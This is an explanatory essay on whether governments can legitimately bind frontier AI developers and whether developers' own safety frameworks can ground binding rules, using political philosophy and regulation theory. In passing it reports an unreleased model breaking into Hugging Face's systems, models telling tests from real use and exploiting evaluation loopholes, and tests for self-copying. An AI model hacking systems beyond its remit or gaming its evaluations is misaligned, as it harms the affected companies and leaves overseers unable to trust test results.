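# The legitimacy of outside AI regulation, and whether developers' own safety frameworks can ground binding rules

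## What is the dispute about?

Frontier AI regulation is the effort by governments to bind frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, can write software, answer expert questions in science and work through long tasks on a computer. The European Union, California and New York have all adopted rules for frontier developers, and under all of them the developer writes much of the content itself. Each developer draws up a safety framework, a document that sets out how it will assess and address severe risks from its models, and the law attaches duties to that document. People disagree about whether this is a sound way to make binding rules. That disagreement rests on an older one about what entitles an outside body to make rules for people who understand the subject far better than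 it does.

Which companies count as frontier developers depends mostly on how much computing went into their models, measured in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at ten times that. Bills in US states often add a test of training cost or revenue, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine regulatory schemes by CSIS, a Washington think tank. An analysis for the California Assembly of Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the state's 2025 law, describes the targets as the developers of "the most powerful and expensive models". Computing is only a proxy for what a model can do, but officials can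 measure it much more easily.

### Inside a safety framework

Anthropic calls its safety framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Most share much the same core idea, which is that developers "pre-commit to safety measures conditional on crossing specific dangerous capability thresholds", as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) put it in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. If a model proves able to do a certain dangerous thing, the company will take certain precautions before going further. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) use a fuller ideal that draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They think a framework should set out how the company finds risks, measures them against a stated tolerance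 and reduces them, as well as who decides and who checks.

Actual frameworks cover these parts unevenly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, compares the twelve that existed in December 2025. The frameworks most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. Their lists of other risks differ. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation and misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend), while Cohere includes malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

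Nine of the twelve define capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new protection. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds "critical capability levels", and in April 2026 it added "tracked" levels in some domains. Each company also decides how bad an outcome must be to count. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The US state bills that CSIS compared set the bar for catastrophic risk far lower, at more than 50 to 100 deaths, depending on the bill, or more than $1 billion in damage.

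The company runs tests to learn whether a model has reached a threshold. A model that looks harmless in a quick trial may prove much more capable with the right tools and instructions, so the result depends partly on the testers' effort. Seven of the twelve companies commit to testing in a way that brings out a model's full ability.

Eleven of the twelve frameworks commit developers to safeguards against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. All twelve commit developers to limiting what users can get a model to do, for instance by training it to refuse or by filtering its answers. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

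At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. A committee of the board oversees the decision, and regulators have no vote under the framework.

### One threshold, from rule to release

OpenAI's rules on cyberattacks show how a developer can tie safeguards to a model's capabilities. The rules set two thresholds, and in September 2026 the company announced that a model had crossed the upper one. The lower threshold, High, covers a model that removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by finding and exploiting useful security flaws automatically. For such a model, the rules require strong security, safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before the company uses it internally on a large scale.

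Critical, the higher threshold, covers a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a stated goal. For this threshold, the 2025 text lists no safeguards but instructs OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

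OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests of the model Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the test material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious and more recent flaws in V8, a piece of browser software. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by human experts, it then broke through a hardened browser and ran commands on the machine running it, and it found a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

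By then OpenAI had held back parts of the work for several weeks. It had paused some training for two weeks after another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it restarted a large training run only on August 28. It also trained Astra to refuse more requests. In tests that tried to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI added monitoring that can stop a task midway and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It then judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the test set by the framework, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on September 3.

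So the framework had some effect, though it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from it and how much from the break-in. All of this is the account of OpenAI, which wrote the threshold, ran the tests, read the results and decided that the safeguards were enough. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 18, 2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework at the time.

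### From one company to twelve

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first, version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. METR's *Published company policies* most recently lists version 3.4. OpenAI (2023) followed Anthropic in December 2023 with its first Preparedness Framework, which it called "a living document". No law required either policy, and each company could have changed or dropped its own at will.

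Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a protocol for evaluating its models for severe risks and reducing those risks. Four more companies joined later. The commitments are voluntary, and CSIS places them among the lightest-touch schemes in its comparison, probably because governments negotiated the text with AI firms in the weeks before the summit.

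Some signatories had yet to publish a framework, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online tracker, lists them separately. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment that more than 100 experts helped to guide, count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of these documents that could be found and still counted twelve developers in September 2026. Some large developers lack a full framework. In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026), whose *AI Safety Index* grades nine leading AI companies, urged four of them to publish one: the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and Mistral in France.

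### What legitimacy means

Legitimacy here means a body's right to make rules that others have reason to obey because of the body's standing, and not only because of the rules' merits. For example, California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within thirty days. A company that thinks thirty days is far too short still has a reason to comply if California has the right to set such deadlines. Without that right, the deadline would only be advice, and the company would have a reason to meet it only if it were a good deadline.

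This right is different from legality, though the two are easy to confuse. A rule is lawful when it is made through the procedure the legal system sets for making rules, and dictatorships have such procedures too. The right also doesn't depend on whether a rule achieves its purpose or whether the public likes it.

SB 53 shows how a law could have some of these qualities and lack others. It is lawful because the California legislature passed it and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. The Trump administration has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but a challenge does not by itself undo a statute. The law's effectiveness is disputed. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the US advocacy group ARI, objects that the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and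 the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The paper also quotes Newsom as conceding that the bill "does a little, not enough". If ARI is right, the law is weak, but California may still have had the right to pass it, in which case developers would have a duty to obey it.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, partly because the law preserves "flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures". Such acceptance makes compliance more likely, but it cannot give the law its authority, because the law would then bind only the companies that approve of it.

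Sociologists, following Max Weber, often use "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that a body has the right to rule, which a survey can measure. Philosophers usually mean the right itself. A regulator might be widely trusted because the public wrongly assumes that its staff check the companies' tests, when they only file the companies' reports. People can also resent an authority that has a good claim on them. Zhu writes that the authority of safety frameworks rests on "the visible propriety of the procedure that produces a judgement". This accounts for why people believe in the frameworks but leaves open whether they should. The dispute over frontier AI is mainly about the right to rule, but belief also matters because a regulator that nobody believes in will struggle to get anything done.

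### The gap in knowledge

Information asymmetry is economists' term for when one party to a deal knows something relevant that the other does not, as the seller of a used car knows its faults. The gap between AI developers and regulators is wide. The developer has the unreleased model, the test results, the record of how its own staff use the system, and the people who can interpret all this. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to mount cyberattacks, but has not published the evaluations. The US government has agreements with five developers to evaluate models before release, but early access under the June 2026 federal order is voluntary, so what the government sees still depends on what a company is willing to show it.

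Developers lack some of the same information that regulators lack. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Full disclosure would give regulators everything developers know, but both could still miss such an ability. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

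The dispute raises three questions. Can an outside regulator legitimately bind developers who know more about AI than it does? Can law be based on commitments that companies wrote for themselves and can rewrite? And does relying on the expertise of the firms it regulates make a regulator better at its job, or does it take away the independence that gave the regulator a claim to make rules?

Supporters of SB 53 such as Anthropic want the law to require published frameworks but leave developers room in how they carry them out. Critics such as ARI and the Future of Life Institute want outsiders to check what companies report about themselves. Zhang and colleagues, writing about China, want the state to make frameworks compulsory and require tests for catastrophic risk. Stelling and colleagues doubt that current frameworks are fit for outside accountability and think they better suit a company's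 internal work on risk. The backers of SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, wanted the state to impose firmer duties of its own, including the ability to shut a model down completely. The Trump administration, which fears overregulation more than gaps in regulation, has asked Congress for a light national law that would override state laws.

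## Can a body that knows less than developers have the right to bind them?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the account of authority that poses the most difficulty for a regulator that knows less than the companies. He called it the service conception in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), because he thought authorities earn their position by serving the people they command. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asked what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". Democratic theorists answer this question differently, and their answer depends much less on who knows most.

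### Authority as a service

Raz's account centres on the normal justification thesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) quotes in full. Applied here, it means roughly that a regulator has authority over a company if the company would act better on the reasons it already has by following the regulator's directives than by relying on its own judgment. Raz adds that directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. For instance, people have reason to pay a fair share towards public goods, and a tax law helps them do so by settling who pays what. He also holds that a directive, once issued, replaces those reasons, so taxpayers follow the law rather than working out their fair share again each year.

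Suppose a law requires developers to spend sixty days testing each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Developers already have a strong reason not to provide such help. Under Raz's thesis, the law binds a developer if and only if the developer would act on that reason better by following the sixty-day rule than by deciding case by case. If so, the rule binds the developer even when sixty days looks excessive.

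Frontier developers seem to be exempt. Outsiders can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and test it using public science. They cannot do this with the most advanced AI models, as Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. On Raz's account, a rule can also bind one company but not a better-informed one. He accepted this, and so doubted that states have all the authority they claim. This is awkward for AI law, which targets the largest developers, because they are the most likely to know better than officials.

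In *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, Peter (2019) imagines a flight attendant who panics during an evacuation and happens to shout the right instructions. The passengers get out, but in her view he had no legitimate authority over them because he did not know what he was doing. She argues that an authority needs expertise "or at least a readiness to defer to expertise", so an agency can make up for its own ignorance by listening to people who know more. But many of the people who know about frontier AI work for the companies, so the agency may end up taking advice from the firms it is supposed to control.

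### What a perfectly informed company would do

Raz's thesis is about how well someone acts on reasons, which depends on more than knowledge. He mentioned bias and weakness of resolve as grounds for letting another person or organisation decide. A developer has an obvious source of bias, since it earns money from releasing models while other people bear much of the risk.

An invented example illustrates how much this can matter. A company can earn $1 billion by releasing a model, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the release causes $5 trillion of harm, mostly to people who have no dealings with the company. The company's assets are worth $500 billion, so it cannot lose more than that, whatever damages a court awards. It knows these numbers exactly and cares only about money.

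| | Gain from release | Loss in a disaster | Expected loss | Expected balance | Release stops paying above a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | $1bn | $500bn | $0.5bn | +$0.5bn | 1 in 500 |
| Society, including the company | $1bn | $5tn | $5bn | −$4bn | 1 in 5,000 |

The company releases the model, and would do so even after another year of refining its risk estimate, because it expects a profit at any risk below 1 in 500. For society, the release is worthwhile only if the risk is below 1 in 5,000. Between those two figures, even a company that knows everything about its model will predictably make the wrong choice. The threat of lawsuits would not stop it either, because it would have to stand to lose $1 trillion, twice what it has.

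A regulator that counted the whole harm could get this decision right with a much less accurate estimate of the risk. Whether it put the risk at 1 in 4,000 or 1 in 300, it would block the release.

The argument depends on the moral premise that a company has a duty not to expose strangers to serious danger for its own profit, whether or not the danger would cost the company money. Raz's test concerns the reasons that apply to the developer, and this duty is one of them. If those reasons were purely commercial, the company in the example would already be acting on them perfectly, and the regulator would have nothing to offer it. Few developers would deny that they have this duty, and their frameworks contain many promises that presuppose it.

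The example assumes an agency that counts all the harm, but a real regulator may choose badly. Officials may fear being blamed for a visible disaster more than they regret a medicine that was never developed. If the true risk were 1 in 100,000 and the agency believed it was 1 in 1,000, the agency would prevent an expected harm of $50 million at a cost of $1 billion. The example also counts only the company's earnings as a benefit, though users often gain far more from a product than its seller does. If users gained another $5 billion, the release would be worth it for society at the original odds.

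Real companies also care about more than money. OpenAI gave something up with its pauses before the release of Astra, and its leaders presumably had motives that the invented firm lacks. On Raz's piecemeal view, a knowledgeable company that really gave full weight to strangers' safety might have no duty to obey a testing rule. But almost every company will think it fits that description. Raz also holds that people must be able to know an authority is legitimate before they are justified in following it. Placani criticises this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. It is especially hard to meet here because a biased company does not usually notice its bias. If each developer decides for itself whether it is exempt, the ones with the worst judgment may be among the most confident.

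### Races and common rules

Even a conscientious developer may need a rule that it cannot make alone. A company that wants to test for sixty days may lose customers and investors to a rival that tests for ten. Raz thought that the ability to secure coordination was "a major, if not the main, factor" in the legitimacy of political authorities, and coordination often requires no superior knowledge. In Peter's example, drivers all have a reason to keep to the same side of the road, but someone has to pick the side. If an authority picks the right, every driver has a reason to keep right, even if the authority's officials are less skilled drivers.

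AI companies in a race are harder to coordinate than drivers. No driver wants to be on the left when everyone else keeps right, but a developer can gain by quietly testing for thirty days when its rivals all test for sixty. A common rule therefore needs enforcement, and a developer's reason to obey it depends partly on confidence that the others will too. The developer's expertise in its own model does not help much here, because it reveals little about what rivals are doing. A public body might know more. Hadfield proposes that developers register their most advanced models with the government and confidentially disclose what they know about them, which would give officials a view across all the companies that no single company has.

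This argument depends on which developers the rule can bind. California cannot slow down a developer in Hangzhou that does no business in the state. If a rule held back careful companies and let reckless ones overtake them, following it would no longer help the careful companies protect anyone. On Raz's account, the rule would then lose its authority over the careful companies.

A developer could accept that it has a duty to strangers but argue that its own safety framework already fulfils that duty. The philosopher A. John Simmons makes a similar argument about citizens. People ought to support human rights, but that does not entitle Amnesty International to bill them, because they may choose another way to help. Likewise, he argues, a duty to support justice does not by itself tie anyone to one particular state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the state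 reply that it differs from other good causes because it sets the shared rules that determine what people owe each other. This reply seems right for testing and release, where companies cut corners in response to what their competitors do, and a dozen separate frameworks cannot replace one common rule. It is much weaker for matters that companies have no need to handle in the same way, such as how they organise their internal safety committees.

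### Expertise and the right to give orders

The philosopher Stephen Darwall argues that passing Raz's test would not by itself give a regulator authority. His example is a financial adviser whose clients would be better off if they followed her instructions exactly. They would be foolish to ignore her, but they do not owe her obedience, and she has no standing to demand it. Similarly, a frontier AI developer might operate more safely if it took instructions from a rival's head of safety, but the rival would have no right to issue them. Raz replied that expertise carries authority only when something else accompanies it, such as a need for coordination.

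Thomas Christiano, a democratic theorist, gives a more troubling example. A man who hates the Nazis agrees to run one of their weapons factories because he knows he will run it badly. He serves his own reasons better by obeying his superiors than by refusing the job, so Raz's thesis seems to give the Nazis authority over him, which almost nobody can accept. Scott Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argues that the thesis also fails as a test of when democratic governments are legitimate, because it is based on how well subjects do by obeying and leaves out their relationship with whoever gives the orders.

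If knowing more does not give a regulator the right to rule, it does not give a developer that right either. In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may operate on patients mainly because they have consented, and her skill explains why it was sensible to consent. The people who would die in an engineered pandemic have given developers no such consent.

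Estlund holds that a justification for political power has to be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, which excludes the crazy and the vicious but includes many people who are simply mistaken. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he applied this to the suggestion that economists should get extra votes. Even if economists do know best, some reasonable citizens could doubt it, and for Estlund that is enough to defeat the proposal. AI companies would find it even harder to win such general acceptance, because leading experts disagree about the danger. Hadfield notes that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio think AI may threaten humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's Turing Award with them, thinks the idea ridiculous. At least some of the world's best-qualified people would therefore share a citizen's doubts about a developer's assurance that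 its model is safe.

Estlund thinks knowledge still matters. If people wanted only a fair procedure, they could replace elections with coin flips, which give everyone equal (zero) influence on the result. He concludes that a law binds because the procedure behind it tends to produce good decisions, at least more often than chance, and does so better than any other procedure that all qualified points of view could accept. He compares it to a jury trial. A jailer who is privately certain that a prisoner is innocent may not release him, even if the jailer is right. A developer that is certain a testing rule is useless is in much the same position. It has to run the tests while it argues for changing the law, although Estlund allows that there must be limits to how bad a binding law can be.

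Defenders of democracy sometimes claim that a large group of voters will outperform any expert. They can cite a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785. If 1,000 people each have a 51% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and they vote independently, the majority will be right about 73% of the time, and with 10,000 people, about 98%. Estlund does not rely on this theorem, because people's errors are often systematic, and a crowd that shares a misconception can do worse than chance. Most people's ideas about how AI models work are probably shared misconceptions. The case for letting a legislature bind developers therefore has to hold even though the developers know more.

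### An equal say over acceptable risk

Christiano's own argument does survive this objection. People who share a society disagree about justice and the common good, yet they need one set of laws. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011), Christiano argues that they can still treat each other as equals, in a way that everyone can see, if they settle these disagreements by giving each person an equal say. Anyone who then ignores the result claims a bigger say than everyone else. A developer that illegally releases a model because it thinks the law is stupid does this, even if it is right about the law.

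Much of what AI law has to settle is how much risk is acceptable, and everyone who would bear the risk has a claim to take part in that decision. Some questions are factual, such as whether a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and a parliament should not settle those by vote. But suppose everyone agreed that a release carried a 1-in-1,000 risk of catastrophe. They would still have to decide whether faster drug research was worth that risk, and whether a company may impose it on people who will never use the product. Machine-learning engineers have no special training in such questions. Similarly, OpenAI's framework sets a far higher bar for severe harm than the state bills do for catastrophic risk, and better laboratory data would not settle which bar to choose.

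In practice, each kind of question depends on the other. A company that has spent 200 hours trying and failing to get dangerous help from a model has to decide whether that is enough to call the model safe. A sensible answer depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, so what looks like a technical finding includes a judgment about acceptable risk. A legislature that sets the tolerable level of risk but leaves all the testing to developers has therefore also given them part of the decision about risk. Judgments about acceptable risk also depend on technical knowledge, since legislators can hardly weigh a benefit that no expert has described to them.

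Peter's conclusion fits this mixture better than either theory does alone. She argues that an authority loses legitimacy if it disregards reliable expertise. But in politics such expertise is often limited or disputed by reasonable people, and authority then has to come from procedures through which people hold one another accountable. A regulator that ignored good evidence about a model's abilities would fail by her standard, and so would a developer that presented the level of risk it was willing to accept as a scientific finding.

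Christiano's argument applies less well across national borders. It works best in what he calls a common world, a society whose members have roughly equal stakes in how it develops because their basic interests are so closely connected. Someone in Lagos may have as much to lose from a San Francisco company's model as someone in Sacramento, but has no vote in California. EU law also applies to American developers whose staff mostly cannot vote in European elections.

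Tacit consent is a stronger argument here than it usually is. John Locke thought that people agree to a government's authority by living under it. David Hume answered that most of them have nowhere else to go, like a man carried onto a ship in his sleep who can leave only by jumping into the sea. A company, by contrast, can read the EU's rules before it enters the European market, and it can stay out at a cost it can calculate, so entering looks a good deal like consent. But this explains only why the company has to obey, and it does nothing for the person in Lagos.

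Christiano also holds that democratic authority lapses when a majority clearly violates the core of someone's democratic or liberal rights, because the vote then no longer treats everyone as an equal. A law that forbade AI researchers to criticise the government would be such a violation, but even a tedious duty to report on safety tests would not come close to one.

### Regulators that nobody elected

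Legislatures pass AI laws, but officials write much of the detail. The European Commission's AI Office, for example, supervises general-purpose models, and its staff are unelected. In a democratic theory described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the elected assembly has authority in its own right, while executive bodies have it only as instruments for carrying out the assembly's decisions. An agency's competence therefore matters more than a legislature's. An agency that cannot tell a good risk assessment from a bad one is a poor instrument, and its incompetence cannot be defended as the voters' choice.

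The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union in the 1990s, distinguished two sources of legitimacy for institutions like this. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' participation, chiefly through elections and public debate. Output legitimacy comes from solving citizens' problems effectively. In 2013, Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which covers the process in between and depends on whether officials work competently and openly, answer for their decisions, and listen to the people affected.

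By these measures, the AI Office has an indirect claim on the input side. Voters elect the European Parliament and the national governments that adopted the AI Act, but they have no say in how the office reads a particular company's report. Its output will be very hard to judge. In the invented example, 999 out of 1,000 releases would go well without a regulator, so a decade without disaster would be almost no evidence that the office had done its job. A lot then depends on how the office works, because people can observe that. But Schmidt thinks good procedure cannot make up for missing participation or bad results, while secrecy, incompetence or special access for industry can undermine the legitimacy that participation and good results provide.

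International bodies have no electorate. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane looked for a standard that such bodies could meet without being democracies. The requirements, as Karlsson Schaffer (2010) summarises them in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, include the continuing consent of democratic states and respect for basic human rights. The body must also provide benefits that states could not otherwise get, follow its own rules, and give outsiders the information they need to check whether it meets these requirements and to challenge its aims.

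This last condition is useful for judging a regulator that knows less than the companies, because it concerns what other people can find out and contest rather than what the regulator's own staff know. An AI body would find it hard to meet in full, since publishing the details of a biological-weapons test could help someone build a weapon. The consent condition is difficult for a different reason. An international body meant to end an AI race would need China's consent, because several of the leading developers are based there, but the consent of an undemocratic government does not show that its people have agreed to anything.

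### The wrong of incompetent rule

The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks defenders of democracy are too tolerant of incompetent rule. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he argues that people have a right not to have high-stakes decisions forced on them by a body that decides incompetently or in bad faith. He also appeals to juries. Jurors who ignored the evidence and convicted a man on a whim would wrong him, even though each juror had one vote. Brennan takes this as a reason to consider epistocracy, Estlund's word for rule by those who know.

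The economist Bryan Caplan put the point against Estlund more bluntly in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), writing that he found "Because I know best" a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test of general acceptability was close to a circular defence of democracy. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund conceded that majorities boss people around as much as experts do. He had never denied that bosses could be legitimate, only that knowing best was enough to make them so.

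Brennan's argument is strong against some possible AI laws. If legislators banned a training technique after confusing it with another, they would wrong the developer, its staff, and perhaps patients waiting for a drug that its model might have helped find. An equal vote in the legislature would not remedy that wrong. Estlund's theory can accommodate much of this, since he also denies that a procedure no better than chance has authority, and he says that jurors who made little effort would undermine the case for obeying them.

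It is much less clear that the argument helps developers. Brennan objects to people who impose serious risks on others without the competence or good faith to do it properly, and a company that releases a dangerous model also imposes such risks. The company may understand the model very well and still be a poor judge of how much danger strangers should accept for its benefit. If governments don't regulate, someone still makes that decision for everyone. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes AI companies that set norms for speech and access at a massive scale as holding "power without recognized authorship". That work is more concerned with what people recognise as legitimate than with who has the right to rule, but the description fits a release decision equally well.

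So incompetence counts against a regulator, but it does not transfer the regulator's powers to the company. At most, Brennan's argument seems to establish that a body making rules for AI developers must understand enough to make those particular rules responsibly. A legislature needs to understand far less to require companies to report break-ins than to tell them how to train a model.

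## How much must a regulator understand to make a justified rule?

How much a regulator must understand depends on what the rule tells a company to do. A regulator needs little technical knowledge to require companies to report any theft of a model within fifteen days, but a great deal to specify how they must protect it. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a company's work at which they apply. A prescriptive rule, which they call technology-based, tells a company what equipment to use or steps to follow. A performance-based rule sets a result and lets the company choose how to reach it. A management-based rule requires the company to study a risk and plan for it, without fixing the method or the result.

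Meat processing illustrates all three kinds of rule. A rule that fixed the cooking temperature would be prescriptive, and a limit on Salmonella in the finished product is performance-based. Since 1996 the US Department of Agriculture has also had a management-based rule, under which each plant works out where contamination could get in, sets its own limits at those points and keeps records.

Coglianese and Lazer think the choice of rule should depend on how alike the companies are and how cheaply the government can measure the result. If companies work in much the same way and their technology is stable, officials can prescribe a method that suits all of them. If officials can measure the result cheaply, they can set a performance standard even for very different companies. The argument for management-based rules is strongest when neither condition holds.

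Frontier AI fits that description fairly well, because developers' methods keep changing, which Coglianese and Lazer count as a kind of variety, and because the harm is hard to measure before it happens. The companies differ less from one another than is usual in such cases. Only about a dozen have frontier safety frameworks, and they build their models in broadly similar ways, whereas one of the chemical-safety rules that Coglianese and Lazer studied covered more than 25,000 sites of many kinds. With so few companies, an AI agency could study each one closely, which a food inspectorate cannot do.

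### One aim, three rules

Suppose a legislature wants to prevent the theft of a model's weights. The table lists a hypothetical rule of each kind and what the regulator would need to know.

| Rule | To write it | To check it | To revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prescriptive:** keep the weights encrypted on machines with no internet connection, and have two employees approve every copy | How thieves get in, which safeguards stop them, and whether those safeguards suit every developer | Whether each safeguard is in place | How attacks and developers' systems have changed, and what works now |
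| **Performance-based:** let no unauthorised person obtain the weights | How much protection the public needs, and against whom | Whether anyone has taken a copy, or could | Whether thieves have become more capable |
| **Management-based:** study how someone could steal the weights, write a plan to stop them, follow it and keep records | What a competent security plan has to cover | Whether the plan deals with the real dangers, and whether staff follow it | What the developers' plans keep missing |

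The prescriptive rule is easy to check but hard to write. This one would inadvertently stop developers from selling access to their models, because a model that serves customers has to answer requests over the internet. A better rule might limit how much data can leave the machines. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, so a thief limited to 10 gigabytes a day would need 100 days to copy it. Officials would have to know how much data a developer sends its customers on a normal day to choose that limit. They would also have to lower the limit once engineers learned to compress the weights.

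Almost anyone could write the performance-based rule, but checking compliance with it is harder. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the company may never notice. A clean record doesn't prove much either, because a developer with a 2% chance of theft each year has an 82% chance of going a decade without one. The agency could hire hackers and require the developer to keep them from getting the weights for sixty days, but it would then need to know whether its hackers were as good as a foreign intelligence service's.

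The management-based rule lets officials leave the choice of safeguards to the developer. For example, the July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required developers to publish how they protected unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). But a regulator still needs expertise to tell whether such a plan is adequate. Coglianese and Lazer argue that if companies have reason to avoid costly safeguards, the regulator must be able to see the data behind the plan, judge whether the plan fits the data, and find out whether the company carries it out. Inspectors of American meat plants found that judging the plan can be the hardest part.

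Coglianese and Lazer show that an agency can discourage planning if it tries to save itself that work by letting companies choose whether to plan and only making them carry out the plans they produce. Suppose a company thinks a safety study has a 10% chance of finding $1 million in savings. The study is worth up to $100,000 to the company. Now add a 10% chance that the study reveals a problem that the agency would make the company spend $2 million to fix. The expected value falls to minus $100,000, before counting the cost of the study, so the company is better off not doing it. The agency therefore has to require planning as well, and be able to recognise a half-hearted plan.

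Developers have their own reasons to guard their weights, which are very expensive to produce. An agency could therefore worry less about theft by business rivals and concentrate on theft that would mainly hurt other people, for instance by a group that wanted help with a weapon.

Officials may know more than the companies about some security threats. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, note that national security agencies have experience with state-backed hackers, some of it classified, that many people in industry lack. They think governments could already write moderately specific rules on securing model weights, although AI-specific attacks and defences are still poorly understood.

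### Making the developer prove it

A legislature could instead forbid a developer to release a model until it has shown that the model is safe enough. Schuett and colleagues suggest that regulators might require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is sufficiently safe. When the agency has to prove danger, a company can gain by keeping quiet about what it knows. Requiring the company to prove safety weakens that incentive, because the model can't be released while its safety is uncertain. This makes the approach attractive for a regulator that knows less than the companies.

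But someone has to judge the proof. Suppose an agency receives twenty safety cases, two of which have a fatal flaw that its staff cannot detect. If it approves them all, 10% of the released models are dangerous. If it approves half of them at random, it will on average approve nine sound models and one dangerous one, which is still 10%. The expected number of dangerous releases halves only because the agency approves half as many models, and reading the safety cases contributes nothing to that reduction.

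Schuett and colleagues think regulators should judge the proof, with help from independent experts until the regulators have enough staff of their own. A court may also have to judge it if a developer challenges a refusal. The legislature, or an agency acting on its instructions, still has to decide how strong the proof must be, since that depends on how much risk people should have to accept.

The proposal relies on the claim that assessing a safety practice is significantly easier than specifying one, which Schuett and colleagues state with little argument. This is often true. A security engineer, for example, can spot a hole in a plan that she could not have written. It's less convincing when a developer says its model lacks some dangerous ability, because the assessor has to think of tests the developer did not run. Schuett and colleagues themselves say that a developer's employees are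 uniquely placed to draw out their own model's abilities, since the best techniques differ from model to model. So an outside assessor is likely to be weakest at judging whether a model has dangerous abilities, which is one of the most important questions.

### The case for holding back

This gives sceptics a good argument for delaying rules, because officials who do not understand a technology may write a mistake into law. Schuett and colleagues imagine a specific rule requiring developers to train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Developers had relied on this method to get models to refuse harmful requests. But by July 2024, research already suggested that engineers might do better by intervening on a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour. A law passed a year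 earlier could have obliged every developer to keep using the older method and given them less reason to work on the newer one.

Officials can avoid that mistake by writing vague rules, but if a law demands "appropriate" safeguards, Coglianese and Lazer warn, neither the company nor the inspector may know what is appropriate. Two inspectors could reach opposite verdicts on the same plan, and the company could not have predicted which it would get. Vague wording also makes it easier for a company to persuade an inspector to accept a convenient reading. Arbitrary verdicts are also unlikely to pass Raz's test of authority, because it is hard to see how a company would do better by following what amounts to a guess.

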